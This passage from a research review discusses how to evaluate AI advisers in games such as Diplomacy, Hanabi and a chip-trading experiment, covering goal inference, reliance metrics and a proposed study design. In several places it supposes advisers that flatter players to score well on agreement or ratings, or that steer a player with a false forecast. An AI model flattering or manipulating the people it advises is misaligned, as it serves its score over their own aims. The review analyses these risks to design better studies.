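Help with the wrong goal can be worse than no help. Puig and colleagues note that earlier helpers, when unsure of the goal, sometimes undid tasks the person had already finished. NOPA reduces this risk by waiting until it has some evidence of the goal, and by putting objects back when it infers that nobody needs them. When it did not put objects back, it made 11.2% more unnecessary changes to the home.

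AssistanceZero can learn from the player's corrections. In one case it built the walls of a house too high. When the player broke one of the extra blocks, the assistant inferred the right height and removed the others. Correcting the mistake took the player one action. Mistakes are easy to correct in Minecraft because players can undo almost anything, but a Diplomacy player who has attacked an ally on an adviser's suggestion can't take the attack back.

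Errors can also come from wrong assumptions about how people play. Laidlaw and colleagues tried training their assistant with simulated players that built almost as efficiently as possible. After three minutes, these players had completed about 80% of a house, while real people had completed 25%. The resulting assistants were the worst of those tested. The best assistants trained with players based on piKL, the mixture of planning and human imitation that Cicero also uses.

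A more basic problem arises when the player's true goal isn't on the helper's list, because Bayes' rule divides probability only among the listed goals. If the player in the maze is looking for a hidden exit instead of a gem, two left turns will still make the helper 88% sure that the player wants the yellow gem. Similarly, if a Diplomacy player wanted above all to stay loyal to Germany, an adviser that considered only winning and survival might read a refusal to attack Germany as caution.

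Some researchers avoid this problem by not inferring a goal. *AvE* (2020) proposes a helper that tries to increase a person's empowerment, roughly their ability to bring about many different outcomes. Such a helper might clear a path without knowing where the person is going. In experiments that included real users, inferring the goal worked better when the list of possible goals was short and correct, but empowerment could work much better when the list was long or wrong.

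Puig and colleagues found that an empowerment helper saved little time in their simulated home, where many objects could matter but only a few did. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) acknowledges that empowerment, which favors keeping options open, may work against people whose goal limits what else they can do. For example, a player who wants a lasting alliance might deliberately give up options by leaving the border with Germany undefended to show trust. An empowerment helper would probably advise against this.

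Household tasks remain a standard test of goal inference. *MindZero* (2026) uses the same task and helping planner as NOPA. It describes the task as hard because the helper can't see everything and doesn't know which objects the person needs, how many, or where they should go, and because each task takes many steps. All of these difficulties have counterparts in Diplomacy, where several other players are also trying to change the person's mind.

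A player can refuse an adviser's suggestion before anything happens, which gives the adviser evidence about the player's goals that a teammate agent may lack. Suppose an adviser assigns equal probability to two goals, an alliance with Germany and as much territory as possible, and suggests attacking Germany. If 90% of players who want the alliance would refuse, and 40% of those who want territory would, one refusal raises the probability that the player wants the alliance to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.4) = 69%, and a second raises it to 84%. By then the adviser should probably either stop suggesting the attack or ask what the player wants.

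## What if following the player's wishes gives a worse result?

An adviser that defers to the player will sometimes help them play badly. If a Diplomacy player refuses a sound attack on Germany and loses three centres as a result, saying that the adviser respected the refusal is a poor defence.

There is a good case for judging advisers by results alone. Everyone can see and count supply centres, unlike intentions. A beginner's plan may be little more than a guess, players change their minds within a single turn, and most of them want to win anyway. An adviser scored on how often it agrees with players could also do well by flattering them. The case is strongest when researchers can measure how much worse players do when advisers follow their wishes, as a 2026 experiment with 243 people tried to do.

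### A game in which every choice has a price

In the *Choose Your Agent* experiment, Zhu, Thain and colleagues had groups of three people trade coloured chips. Each colour had a different value for each player, and players knew only their own values. On each turn, one player made an offer, such as seven red chips for three green ones. The other two decided privately whether to accept, and if both did, the software picked one of them at random for the trade. The game ended after nine turns. A player's surplus was how much the value of their chips had grown. Players received $10 plus a bonus that depended on their surplus and averaged $4.50.

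Each group played three games in random order, with a different kind of AI help in each:

- The *Advisor* recommended an offer or a reply and gave its reasons. The player could use the recommendation, change it or ignore it.
- The *Coach* commented on a move that the player had already drafted.
- The *Delegate* made the move itself. The player could read its reasons but couldn't change or veto the move.

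All three ran on the same language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. Players chose on every turn whether to use the help, so even in a Delegate game they made many of the moves themselves. The other players couldn't see who was using AI.

| | Players who would choose it for another game | Change in group surplus | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advisor | 44% | +0.006 | 0.89 |
| Coach | 15% | +0.026 | 0.51 |
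| Delegate | 19% | +0.084 | 0.033 |

The remaining 21% of players wanted no AI help. Group surplus is the group's gain as a share of what perfect trading would have given it. Access to the Delegate raised surplus by about a sixth over the 0.537 that groups without AI had averaged in an earlier study, and it was the only kind of help with a statistically significant effect.

Zhu and colleagues attribute the result to what they call a human filter. In the Advisor games, accepted offers that players made with the AI's help created an average surplus of 3.20 units, compared with 2.68 for offers they made alone. But players asked the Advisor for only 55% of their offers. They changed 29% of its recommendations, more often making the trade smaller than larger. In the Coach games, only 30.5% of users changed their offer after reading the comments. When deciding whether to accept someone else's offer,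 they kept to their first decision 96% of the time, even against the Coach's advice.

This looks like strong evidence for judging collaboration by its results. People received good proposals, lost some of the benefit by editing or ignoring them, and then said they would like the same arrangement again.

### How much did they lose?

The evidence for the loss is inconclusive. The researchers made three comparisons, which raises the chance of getting a significant result by luck. After they corrected for this, the p-value for the Delegate rose from 0.033 to 0.10, above the usual threshold of 0.05. They also compared each kind of help with earlier groups that had no AI, so differences between the participants could have affected the result.

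The size of the gain is also a little suspicious. Groups with the Delegate reached about 0.62 (0.537 + 0.084), but when the model played all three seats in simulation, it reached only 0.595. People used the Delegate for about half of their offers, so it is odd that they did better than the all-AI group. Part of the gain may be due to luck or to something else besides the model's bargaining skill.

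Editing seems to have done little damage. The accepted trades show where the difference between the Advisor and Delegate games came from:

| | Advisor games | Delegate games |
|---|---|---|
| Trades from offers made with AI | 158 | 160 |
| Average surplus from each | 3.20 | 3.29 |
| Trades from offers made without AI | 157 | 186 |
| Average surplus from each | 2.68 | 3.11 |

Multiplying these figures gives about 179 more units of surplus in the Delegate games, about 158 of them from offers people made without AI. People used the Delegate for a smaller share of their offers (49%) than the Advisor, so people ignoring the AI doesn't explain the difference either. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the Delegate's bolder offers improved trading for everyone, but acknowledge that better bargainers may have chosen to play by hand in those games.

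Players may still have lost something by filtering the Advisor's offers, because those offers did create more surplus than the ones people made alone. But players had reasons to be wary. The model took about ten seconds of a 60-second turn to answer, which left less time to study its advice. The researchers also deliberately left out of the instructions that it bargained better than people.

Keeping control also cost players little. If bonuses rose in proportion to surplus, a player would have earned roughly 60 cents more over the three games by using the Delegate instead of the Advisor. One player who preferred the Advisor liked having "full control". Giving up 60 cents to play the game oneself seems reasonable, though players didn't know the amount, and it would probably be larger with a stronger model.

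The researchers could call any of this a loss only because they had set each chip's value. Their design deliberately leaves out players' own goals. If a player traded chips one for one because it seemed fair, and a bolder trade would have created more value, the difference counted as a loss whatever the player thought of it. Zhu and colleagues point out that such swaps can also show that a person is trustworthy, but with anonymous partners and only nine turns, players had little chance to benefit from a good reputation.

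In Diplomacy, an Austrian player who passes up an Italian supply centre to stay friendly with Italy may be making a mistake, or may be getting something that matters more to them than the centre. The game doesn't assign each player a private value for an alliance, so researchers can't use one to tell which it is.

### Don't most people just want to win?

Most players probably want to win, among other things, which is a good reason to keep measuring results. But players who want a good result can still disagree about which help they want.

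The cooperative card game Hanabi is a good test because the players share one official aim. In *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi* (Siu, Peña et al., 2021), 29 people played three games with each of two AI partners. SmartBot follows rules that a programmer wrote. Other-Play had learned the game by playing it, and at the time no other program had scored higher with unfamiliar partners. Team scores didn't differ significantly between the two partners, but people clearly preferred SmartBot. They trusted it more, understood it better and felt that it understood them better.

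Some people preferred the partner with whom they had scored much less. Three players reached 24 points out of 25 with Other-Play, and all three gave SmartBot the strongest preference the questionnaire allowed. These are their totals over three games, out of a possible 75:

| | With Other-Play | With SmartBot |
|---|---|---|
| Participant 6 | 57 | 28 |
| Participant 19 | 68 | 48 |
| Participant 20 | 70 | 35 |

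Players complained that Other-Play ignored their hints. One said, "I gave him information and he just throws it away." They may have cared about playing as a team as well as about points. They may also have underrated a partner whose good moves they didn't understand. Points were worth little money to them, since everyone received $10 and only the top scorer got another $50.

In their larger 2025 follow-up, Siu and colleagues paid players a dollar for each point of their average score. Even so, the correlation between the team's score and the player's rating of the teamwork was only 0.35. When they left out a partner that moved at random, it fell to 0.20, which means the score accounted for about 4% of the variation in ratings. Ten more points in the game were associated with only two more points on a 35-point rating scale.

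In the follow-up, people rated some learned partners among the highest, so they don't dislike learned partners as such. They also rated SmartBot and Other-Play similarly, unlike in 2021. The mix of players might explain this change, because in 2021 mainly experienced players disliked Other-Play, while the ten less experienced players rated the two partners about the same. The finding that score and preference are weakly linked has held up better than the finding that people prefer SmartBot.

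A more recent Hanabi study is less useful on this point. In *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork*, Attig, Wiebel-Herboth and colleagues (2026) had 94 students play with another person, a rule-based program and a learned one to validate two questionnaires, one on how cooperative a partner seems and one on how far the pair feels like a team. Both questionnaires distinguished between better and worse partners. However, the learned program had trained with only one other program, and programs trained this way tend to play badly with anyone else, so a low rating could simply reflect a low score.

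People can also dislike help that achieves the result for them. In the virtual-reality study *What Can I Do for You*, published in 2026, 24 players had to push coloured stones onto matching circles to open a door. Each of them tried four modes:

| Mode | Workload (0–20) | Game experience (higher is better) | Players who liked it most |
|---|---|---|---|
| The player works alone | 7.23 | 5.47 | 3 |
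| The player gives commands and the companion carries them out | 5.59 | 6.16 | 10 |
| They discuss a plan and carry it out together | 5.06 | 5.89 | 11 |
| The companion does everything | 3.69 | 2.61 | 0 |

Nobody chose the last mode, although it was the best choice for anyone who cared only about opening the door with the least effort. One player described it as "more like an experience or guidance than a game".

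The study's test of automation is a little unfair, since players had nothing to do in that mode and several said the puzzle was easy enough to solve alone. One of them would have liked an AI to take over the repetitive daily tasks in another game, *Genshin Impact*. People seem happy to hand over the parts of a game they find boring.

Even when a player wants to win, a standard measure of results can be misleading. *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) describes a chess position in which AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, forced a draw by pushing a pawn. It had calculated that the game would be drawn anyway, so by its estimate the move did not worsen the result. A grandmaster called it the worst of the drawing moves in practice. The others were also safe, and they gave the opponent a chance to make a mistake.

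It would have been better for AlphaZero to estimate its results against human opponents, as someone who favours outcome measures could argue. But it would still help to know what the player wanted. For example, a tired player who needed only a draw might be glad to end the game at once.

A Hanabi player may want something other than the highest average score. According to *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (2022), experienced players are especially excited about perfect games, which are often much harder to achieve than a score of 23 or 24. Suppose that a risky plan reaches a perfect 25 in 30% of games and 20 in the rest, while a safe plan always reaches 23. The risky plan averages 21.5, so an adviser that maximised the average would recommend the safe one. A player who wanted a perfect game would be right to ignore that advice. The study reports both the average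 score and the share of perfect games, and the second is the better measure for that player.

### Can anyone know what a player wants?

Measuring an intention is harder than counting supply centres. When the researchers in the virtual-reality study asked people what kind of player they considered themselves to be, most struggled to answer at first. They did better when asked which games they played and what attracted them.

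Even then, people's answers were only a rough guide to the help they wanted. Of the nine people the researchers classed as task-oriented, five preferred to give commands, three to discuss a plan and one to play alone.

Players can answer narrow questions about their intentions more easily than broad ones. A Diplomacy player who can't describe their style of play can probably say whether they want to stay allied with Germany this year. Their orders and messages also reveal part of their plans. The player's answer may still be wrong or incomplete, but the assumption that they want territory may be too.

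The objection about novices is stronger. Someone who learned the rules an hour ago may enter orders almost at random, and an adviser that supported those orders would be no help. Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues (2023) found that people plan more deeply as they become more expert, so beginners tend to look less far ahead.

A beginner's way of playing can also change quickly. Fukai (2026), in *Guo ら*, summarises an experiment in which 32 students played 709 games across three competitive games. Within about ten games, they had mostly shifted from taking the largest immediate gain to planning further ahead. On measures specific to each game, 11 of 12, 10 of 11 and 8 of 9 players improved. Advice based on the assumption, drawn from the first few games, that a student liked quick gains would soon have been out of date.

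The students changed how they chose moves, but they may well have wanted the same thing throughout. A beginner at Diplomacy can want to stay friends with Germany without knowing which orders would achieve it. An adviser can be very useful to that player if it starts from the aim and corrects the orders. PHOLUS's message advice starts from the orders instead.

Aims can change too. A player who wanted an alliance with Germany will probably give up that aim if Germany attacks, and a researcher who still judged the player by it would count a sensible decision as a failure. It makes more sense to judge each piece of advice by what the player wanted at the time. Researchers who count centres avoid this problem only by assuming that every player wants territory throughout the game.

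### An adviser that only agrees

An adviser could score perfectly on agreement by repeating the player's initial orders as its advice. Whenever the player kept those orders, agreement and equivalence would both be 1, even though the adviser had contributed nothing.

This objection is decisive against scoring an adviser on agreement, but it doesn't apply to measuring whether players get what they want. The copying adviser would score zero on a measure of gain like the one Gao and colleagues used in Honor of Kings, because the player would get no further towards their own aim than without the adviser.

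Player ratings are open to a subtler kind of flattery. In the 2025 Hanabi study, players could press a button when their partner's last move looked questionable. In 43% of the cases where they pressed it after the partner had played a card, the complaint was fair, because the partner already had enough information to know that the card was unplayable.

A good move can look like a mistake. Siu and colleagues cite AlphaGo's move 37 against Lee Sedol, which people first took for an error and later recognised as the turning point of the game. They suggest that developers could train an AI teammate to avoid such moves, so that people like it more, or have someone explain the moves beforehand. A developer who cared only about players' ratings might well choose the first option, and the team would lose some of its best moves. Measuring game outcomes as well would show how much this hurt the team's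 results.

### Why did the player refuse?

Suppose an adviser recommends attacking Munich, which would take a centre from Germany, and the player refuses. The right measure depends on why she refused.

The player may be wrong about how to get what she wants. She wants territory, but she thinks Germany has defended Munich when it hasn't. The result should count here, because refusing the advice left her with one centre fewer, which is worse by her own standard. A good adviser would show her its forecast of Germany's orders and try to change her mind.

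Or she may know that Munich is empty and leave it alone because she wants to keep the alliance. Researchers should then mainly measure how well the alliance goes, and also record that she gave up a centre for it. The adviser could still fail her by suggesting a message that offends Germany, or by never telling her what she is losing by keeping the alliance.

The player may also have no settled aim. She may have learned the rules that morning and have only a feeling that attacking a friendly neighbour is wrong. A good result is then a sensible default goal for the AI, because the rules reward territory and a player with more territory usually has more options when she decides what she wants. But researchers should also ask her afterwards whether she enjoyed the game and would want the same help again, since the players in the virtual-reality study disliked a good result that they had no part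 in.

The orders are the same in all three cases, so a researcher can't tell from the orders alone which case applies. The bargaining experiment has the same problem, because a trader who reduced the Advisor's offer may have misjudged its value, wanted to seem fair or followed a habit.

What players do after learning that their plan gives a worse result can help show what they want. A player who held back only because she thought Munich was defended will probably attack when she learns that it's empty, while one who values the alliance probably won't. A player without a settled aim could do either, perhaps depending on how the adviser words the advice.

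Zijlstra, who refuses to build German fleets, clearly has another aim, which is to avoid disaster. A fair test of his adviser would therefore also count how often his games as Germany ended in one. His average result still matters because it gives him an idea of how much he gives up by being cautious.

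## What must a study record to tell help from steering?

An adviser that changes a player's orders is helping if the change serves what the player wants and steering if it doesn't, even if the player gains territory. To tell the two apart, researchers need to know what the player was aiming for and what she would have done without the advice. No study of game advice seems to have recorded everything this requires, but existing studies supply almost every part.

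### A design built from existing parts

A Diplomacy study could combine seven records:

| Record | What it adds | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| The player's stated goal | A standard that belongs to the player | A captured centre counts as a success even if it cost her an ally she wanted |
| Initial orders, entered before any advice | What she planned to do anyway | The adviser gets credit for moves she had already chosen |
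| Advice given or withheld at random | A fair comparison | Differences between players or positions look like effects of the advice |
| Final orders | What she did after the advice | Nobody knows whether she took it |
| The result | What the orders achieved | An adviser that agrees with players while they lose looks successful |
| Her later verdict | Whether she stands by the change | A change she regrets looks the same as one she welcomes |
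| Later play without the adviser | What she has learned | Teaching and dependence look the same |

The PHOLUS trial recorded the middle four and included a survey after each game. Gu and colleagues also asked players during the game how friendly each opponent seemed. That comes close to asking about alliances, but a player can find Germany friendly and still plan to attack it. It would be better to ask players, before the first turn and again every few turns, whether there is any power they want to stay allied with.

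Once a study has recorded players' stated goals, researchers could also randomise whether the adviser receives them. If players got closer to their goals when the adviser received them, that would be direct evidence that advice should take account of intention.

A study needs a measure of the result that fits the player's goal, as well as a count of centres. Counting centres also requires deciding when one has been gained. Gu and colleagues count a centre as gained once a unit enters it in spring, before ownership officially changes, because the unit usually stays. This gives spring advice some credit, but it also counts raids that fail to hold the centre until autumn.

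Rahimirad, Gergerli and colleagues (2025) recorded both game outcomes and players' ratings in *Bayesian Social Deduction with Graph-Informed Language Models*. Their program joined human players in Avalon, a game in which a loyal team tries to identify hidden traitors. It won 67% of its games against people, and in surveys afterwards players rated it as more helpful than rival programs. The program did well on both measures, though players may rate any teammate more kindly after a win.

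General ratings also predict behaviour only loosely. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) found a correlation of 0.425 between how much people said they relied on an AI and how often they agreed with its advice, so reported reliance accounts for only about 18% of the variation in agreement. Asking a Diplomacy player about a particular order would be more informative than asking how much she trusts the adviser.

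Later play without the adviser matters because an adviser can improve every game it assists with and still teach the player nothing. Knowledge at Wharton's *Should AI Nudge You or Tell You What to Do* describes an experiment designed to test whether relying on an AI has costs even when its advice is correct. About 300 chess players, 36 of them titled, played full games under three conditions. RealKM (2026), reporting on chess research of this kind, writes that AI support nearly always improves decisions but that the improvement doesn't always last. Researchers at Harvard's engineering school (SEAS) also treated accuracy and longer-term learning as separate targets when they trained an AI to support decisions about patients.

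The PHOLUS design can't test learning, because almost everyone gets some advice. Testing that would require a second random draw that leaves some players without an adviser for whole games, followed by a game in which nobody has an adviser.

### Appropriate reliance and its two rates

Researchers who study AI advice outside games have a standard way of scoring how well people use it. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, have each person make a decision, see the advice and then decide again. They leave out the cases in which the first decision already matched the advice, because nobody can tell whether a person who then keeps that decision is relying on the AI or on themselves. From the remaining cases they calculate two rates:

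Relative AI reliance = (wrong at first, advice right, person switches) / (wrong at first, advice right)

Relative self-reliance = (right at first, advice wrong, person stays) / (right at first, advice wrong)

Suppose a person's first answer is wrong in ten cases where the advice is right, and she switches to the advice in six of them. Her relative AI reliance is 0.6. If her first answer is right in five cases where the advice is wrong, and she keeps it in four of them, her relative self-reliance is 0.8. Someone who always follows the advice scores 1 on AI reliance and 0 on self-reliance, and someone who never follows it scores the reverse.

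In their experiment, 200 people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Schemmer and colleagues chose the reviews so that the AI was wrong about half of them. Half of the participants also saw which words had influenced the AI:

| | Advice only | Advice with highlighted words |
|---|---|---|
| Relative AI reliance | 29.6% | 38.9% |
| Relative self-reliance | 71.9% | 69.5% |

People were therefore much better at resisting bad advice than at accepting good advice. The highlighting seems to have helped them accept good advice, though the effect was barely significant (p = 0.05). The small fall in self-reliance could easily be chance. Neither group clearly met Schemmer and colleagues' standard for fully appropriate reliance, which requires a person with advice to do better than both the person alone and the AI alone.

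A single rate would hide a trade-off between relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that used examples raised the first and lowered the second. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports that explanations raised the overall share of appropriate decisions by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. The explanations made people follow the AI more, which raises that share whenever the advice is usually right, but they didn't measurably help people tell right advice from wrong.

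Researchers also classify some cases differently, such as when a person starts out wrong, gets wrong advice and still ends up right. According to *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, one scheme counts this as appropriate reliance, while the scheme of Schemmer and colleagues leaves it out.

Both rates depend on a known right answer. A hotel review is either genuine or fake, but a Diplomacy order can be right for a player who wants territory and wrong for one who wants to keep an ally. Even if every player wanted territory, a sensible order could fail because players reveal their orders at once and an opponent may have guessed well. Rock–Paper–Scissors is an extreme case because no move is right every time. In an experiment by Ortner, people who played it with advice from an algorithm often used the advice too little, particularly after early errors. Researchers who score reliance in such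 games should judge a move by what the player could have known when she made it.

### When people heed advice, and when they should

Connect Four suits this kind of scoring better. Two players take turns dropping discs into a grid, trying to line up four, and a computer can work out the best move in any position. In *When Do Humans Heed AI Agents’ Advice?*, Dunning, Fischhoff and Davis (2024) had people play ten games with an AI that had received a low, medium or high amount of training. On each turn, players proposed a move, saw the AI's recommendation and then made their actual move.

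Players with the highly skilled AI improved at first but soon stopped, because they relied on it uncritically. Players with the less skilled AIs relied on them too little. It made no difference whether the AI recommended a single move or showed probabilities.

Gu and colleagues criticise this study, among others, for ignoring player intention. The criticism is fair about the AI's advice, which did not take the proposed move into account. But Dunning and colleagues did record what each player intended before seeing the advice.

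That result also shows why a high rate of following good advice isn't enough. A player who copies a strong adviser gets good results and a perfect score for relative AI reliance, but may not know when to stop copying.

People may use advice better with more practice. *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* describes experiments that gave people many chances to decide whether to use an AI. The participants considered their own confidence, the AI's stated confidence and its record, and their choices were close to optimal. Some could judge an AI's accuracy without feedback by checking its answers to questions they were sure about. This kind of checking would probably work less well for a Diplomacy novice, who is sure of very little.

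Steering is clearest when the advice contains no information. UC Merced's *Study: People Facing Life-or-Death Choice Put Too Much Trust in AI* describes a simulation in which people made a choice, heard a robot's randomly generated opinion and chose again. When the robot disagreed, people changed their minds about two-thirds of the time, and their accuracy fell from about 70% to about 50%.

Giving random advice to attentive players would spoil a game of Diplomacy, but the adviser could recommend an order at random only when Cicero's value function rates two orders almost equally. If players tend to switch to whichever of the two it recommends, the advice is changing their choices without making them better off.

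Part of that pull could be social. *Drivers and influence of social conformity on decision making in human-AI teams* separates informational influence, where people follow others because those others may know something, from normative influence, where people follow to fit in. Informational influence was about as strong with AIs as with people, but normative influence was weaker with AIs and disappeared when information about accuracy was prominent. An adviser that displayed its past accuracy might therefore put less social pressure on players.

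### Blaming the wrong adviser

A player's judgement at the end of a game is only as reliable as their understanding of what went wrong. Parakh and Feigh (2026), in *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback*, analysed how 26 people played six rounds of a naval battle game with two AI advisers. Over seven minutes, each player split five aircraft between defending their own carrier and attacking the enemy's. DefenseAI recommended how many to send to defend, and OffenseAI how many to send to attack.

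Defence timing mattered most. Players tended to score highest when they waited and then launched defenders gradually, but DefenseAI favoured launching several as soon as the enemy arrived. Attack timing mattered less, and OffenseAI favoured attacking early.

After a bad game, players who had attacked early often attacked late in the next one but kept the same approach to defence. This moved them away from OffenseAI's advice, even though the defence had more to do with the score. Parakh and Feigh call this biased error attribution. They suggest that players connected losing with too little defence, and that holding aircraft back from the attack seemed the most obvious remedy.

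The evidence is weaker on whom the players blamed. Parakh and Feigh asked them after each game whether either adviser had made a bad suggestion, but they infer blame from changes in play and don't report an analysis of the answers. Players who had defended in DefenseAI's style also changed their overall approach fairly often after bad games, so they didn't all overlook the defence. The order of the games could explain some of the changes. Difficulty followed a fixed sequence in which an easier game always came after a hard one, so players may have been responding to the new enemy. The "best" defence is also only the one that scored highest in these games.

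A Diplomacy game gives players many chances to blame the wrong advice. Suppose a French player loses Marseilles and blames the adviser's latest suggestion, when she actually lost it because she ordered her army away two turns earlier. If researchers question her only after three hours of play, they will record her opinion of the wrong advice. They should ask about an order soon after she gives it, then show her the same turn after the game and ask again, when she knows what the order led to.

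### Sharing a decision without sharing the reasons

A player and an adviser can agree on an order for different reasons. A player may have France support a German attack on Denmark to please Germany, while the adviser recommends the same order because it weakens England. They agree this turn, but the adviser may recommend attacking Germany next turn.

Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, studied this difference with 121 people and a set of everyday moral dilemmas, not a game. They used a questionnaire to measure each person's values and worked out which option those values favoured. In one dilemma, the choice is between a friend's birthday party and preparing for a presentation at work. These are the three advisers' replies to someone who puts caring for others above achievement:

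| Advice | What it shares with the person's values | Share of choices |
|---|---|---|
| Go, because being there shows that you care | Decision and reasons | 31% |
| Go, because it will strengthen your reputation | Decision only | 29% |
| Stay home, because a friendship lasts better if you don't overextend yourself | Reasons only | 40% |

People most often wanted to ask the adviser that shared their reasons but recommended the other option. So people sometimes prefer an adviser that disagrees with their decision to one that agrees.

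When two advisers recommended the same favoured option, their reasons made no detectable difference (31% against 29%), so the study doesn't show that people care more about reasons than decisions. It also had no adviser that differed on both the decision and the reasons, which would have shown whether people simply liked hearing the other side. Park and colleagues inferred the favoured decision from the questionnaire, so some participants may have agreed with the adviser that was meant to oppose them.

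The preference also disappeared when people chose advisers for new tasks. The share who wanted no adviser rose from 12% for consultation to 27% for drafting a message and 38% for acting on their behalf. Someone may like an adviser's reasoning and still want to make the decision themselves.

A game study should ask players to explain their initial orders in a few words. "Hold in Burgundy, to reassure Germany" is much more useful than "Hold in Burgundy".

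### One turn, several verdicts

Take an invented autumn turn in which a player runs France. She has told the researchers that she wants to keep Germany as an ally. She enters her orders, sees the advice and changes one of them:

| Unit | Initial order | Advice | Final order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Army in Spain | Hold | Hold | Hold |
| Fleet in Brest | To the English Channel | To the English Channel | To the English Channel |
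| Army in Paris | To Picardy | To Burgundy | To Picardy |
| Army in Burgundy | Hold | To Munich | To Munich |

Munich is a German supply centre, and Germany has left it empty because it trusts France. The attack succeeds. The usual measures give these values:

| Measure | Value |
|---|---|
| Agreement before the advice | 2/4 = 0.50 |
| Agreement after the advice | 3/4 = 0.75 |
| Equivalence, before and after | 0 |
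| Disagreements in which she switched | 1 of 2 |
| Persuasion, applied to the adviser | 1, because the attack was absent from her initial orders |
| Change in supply centres | +1 |
| Alliance with Germany | Broken |

Without the last row, this looks like a success. The advice changed her mind, she didn't follow it blindly, and she gained a centre.

The two reliance rates could support either view, depending on whose goal defines the right answer. If the right answer is the order that gains the most territory, she was wrong at first and took correct advice, which raises her relative AI reliance. If it is the order that keeps Germany as an ally, she was right at first and gave in to wrong advice, which lowers her relative self-reliance.

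Even the broken alliance doesn't prove steering, because she may have stopped wanting the alliance. Perhaps Italy showed her a message in which Germany offered to help attack Marseilles. So researchers also need to ask her, "When you submitted these orders, did you still want to keep Germany as an ally?" They should ask after she submits the orders but before anyone reveals them, so that the attack's success can't influence her answer.

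If she answers no and mentions Italy's message, she has changed her mind, and the researchers can check that the message exists. If her reason came from the adviser, they should check that it was true, since the adviser could also steer her with a false forecast of a German attack. If she answers yes, the advice led her to act against her own aim. She may not have realised that taking Munich would end the alliance, or she may have assumed that the adviser knew best. On some turns, the researchers could tell her that the attack would probably end the alliance and let her revise the order. If she then withdraws the attack, she probably had not accepted losing the alliance when she followed the advice.

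People can also invent reasons for what they have already done, so a study shouldn't rely on her answer alone. It can check by comparing turns when players see the advice with turns when the advice is hidden. Suppose players attack a stated ally on 15% of turns when they see advice to do so, and on 5% when similar advice is hidden. Seeing the advice then caused about two-thirds of the attacks in the first group. The players' answers help show how many of them still wanted the alliance.

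### What the extra questions cost

A player who has just written "keep Germany as an ally" may feel bound by it, or may think about alliances more than she otherwise would. Researchers can measure this effect by asking only a random half of the players to write down a goal. If the two halves treat their neighbours differently, asking for a goal has changed how they play.

Interruptions can also put players off. In *Oops, Not Now*, Li, Maram and colleagues (2026) tested an AI helper called PEARL in a puzzle game that teaches parallel programming. By default, it commented whenever a player added a link to the puzzle. At least five of the ten participants minimised or abandoned it. Four found its explanations useful in some situations where they had asked for help. PEARL interrupted with advice rather than research questions, but badly timed questions would probably annoy players in much the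 same way. A study of Diplomacy could ask its questions while players who have submitted their orders are waiting for the others.

Players also have little time to answer questions. In the 2024 Cicero games, they already had to label every message within ten-minute turns, and Wongkamjan and colleagues thought that newcomers might need 15 minutes. Over 14 turns, the extra five minutes per turn would add 70 minutes to a session of about three hours. Two 20-second questions per turn would add about nine minutes. Researchers could save the longer question for turns when a player adopts advice that conflicts with her goal, and ask it on a few other turns too, so that she doesn't take the question as a sign that something is wrong.

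The biggest obstacle is probably the number of games required. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between 5% and 15% in the invented example, a study would need about 140 turns where the player sees advice to attack a stated ally and another 140 where the same advice is hidden. If such advice came up on one turn in five, the study would need about 1,400 player turns, compared with 1,070 in the whole PHOLUS trial. The number needed would be higher still because turns in the same game depend on one another.
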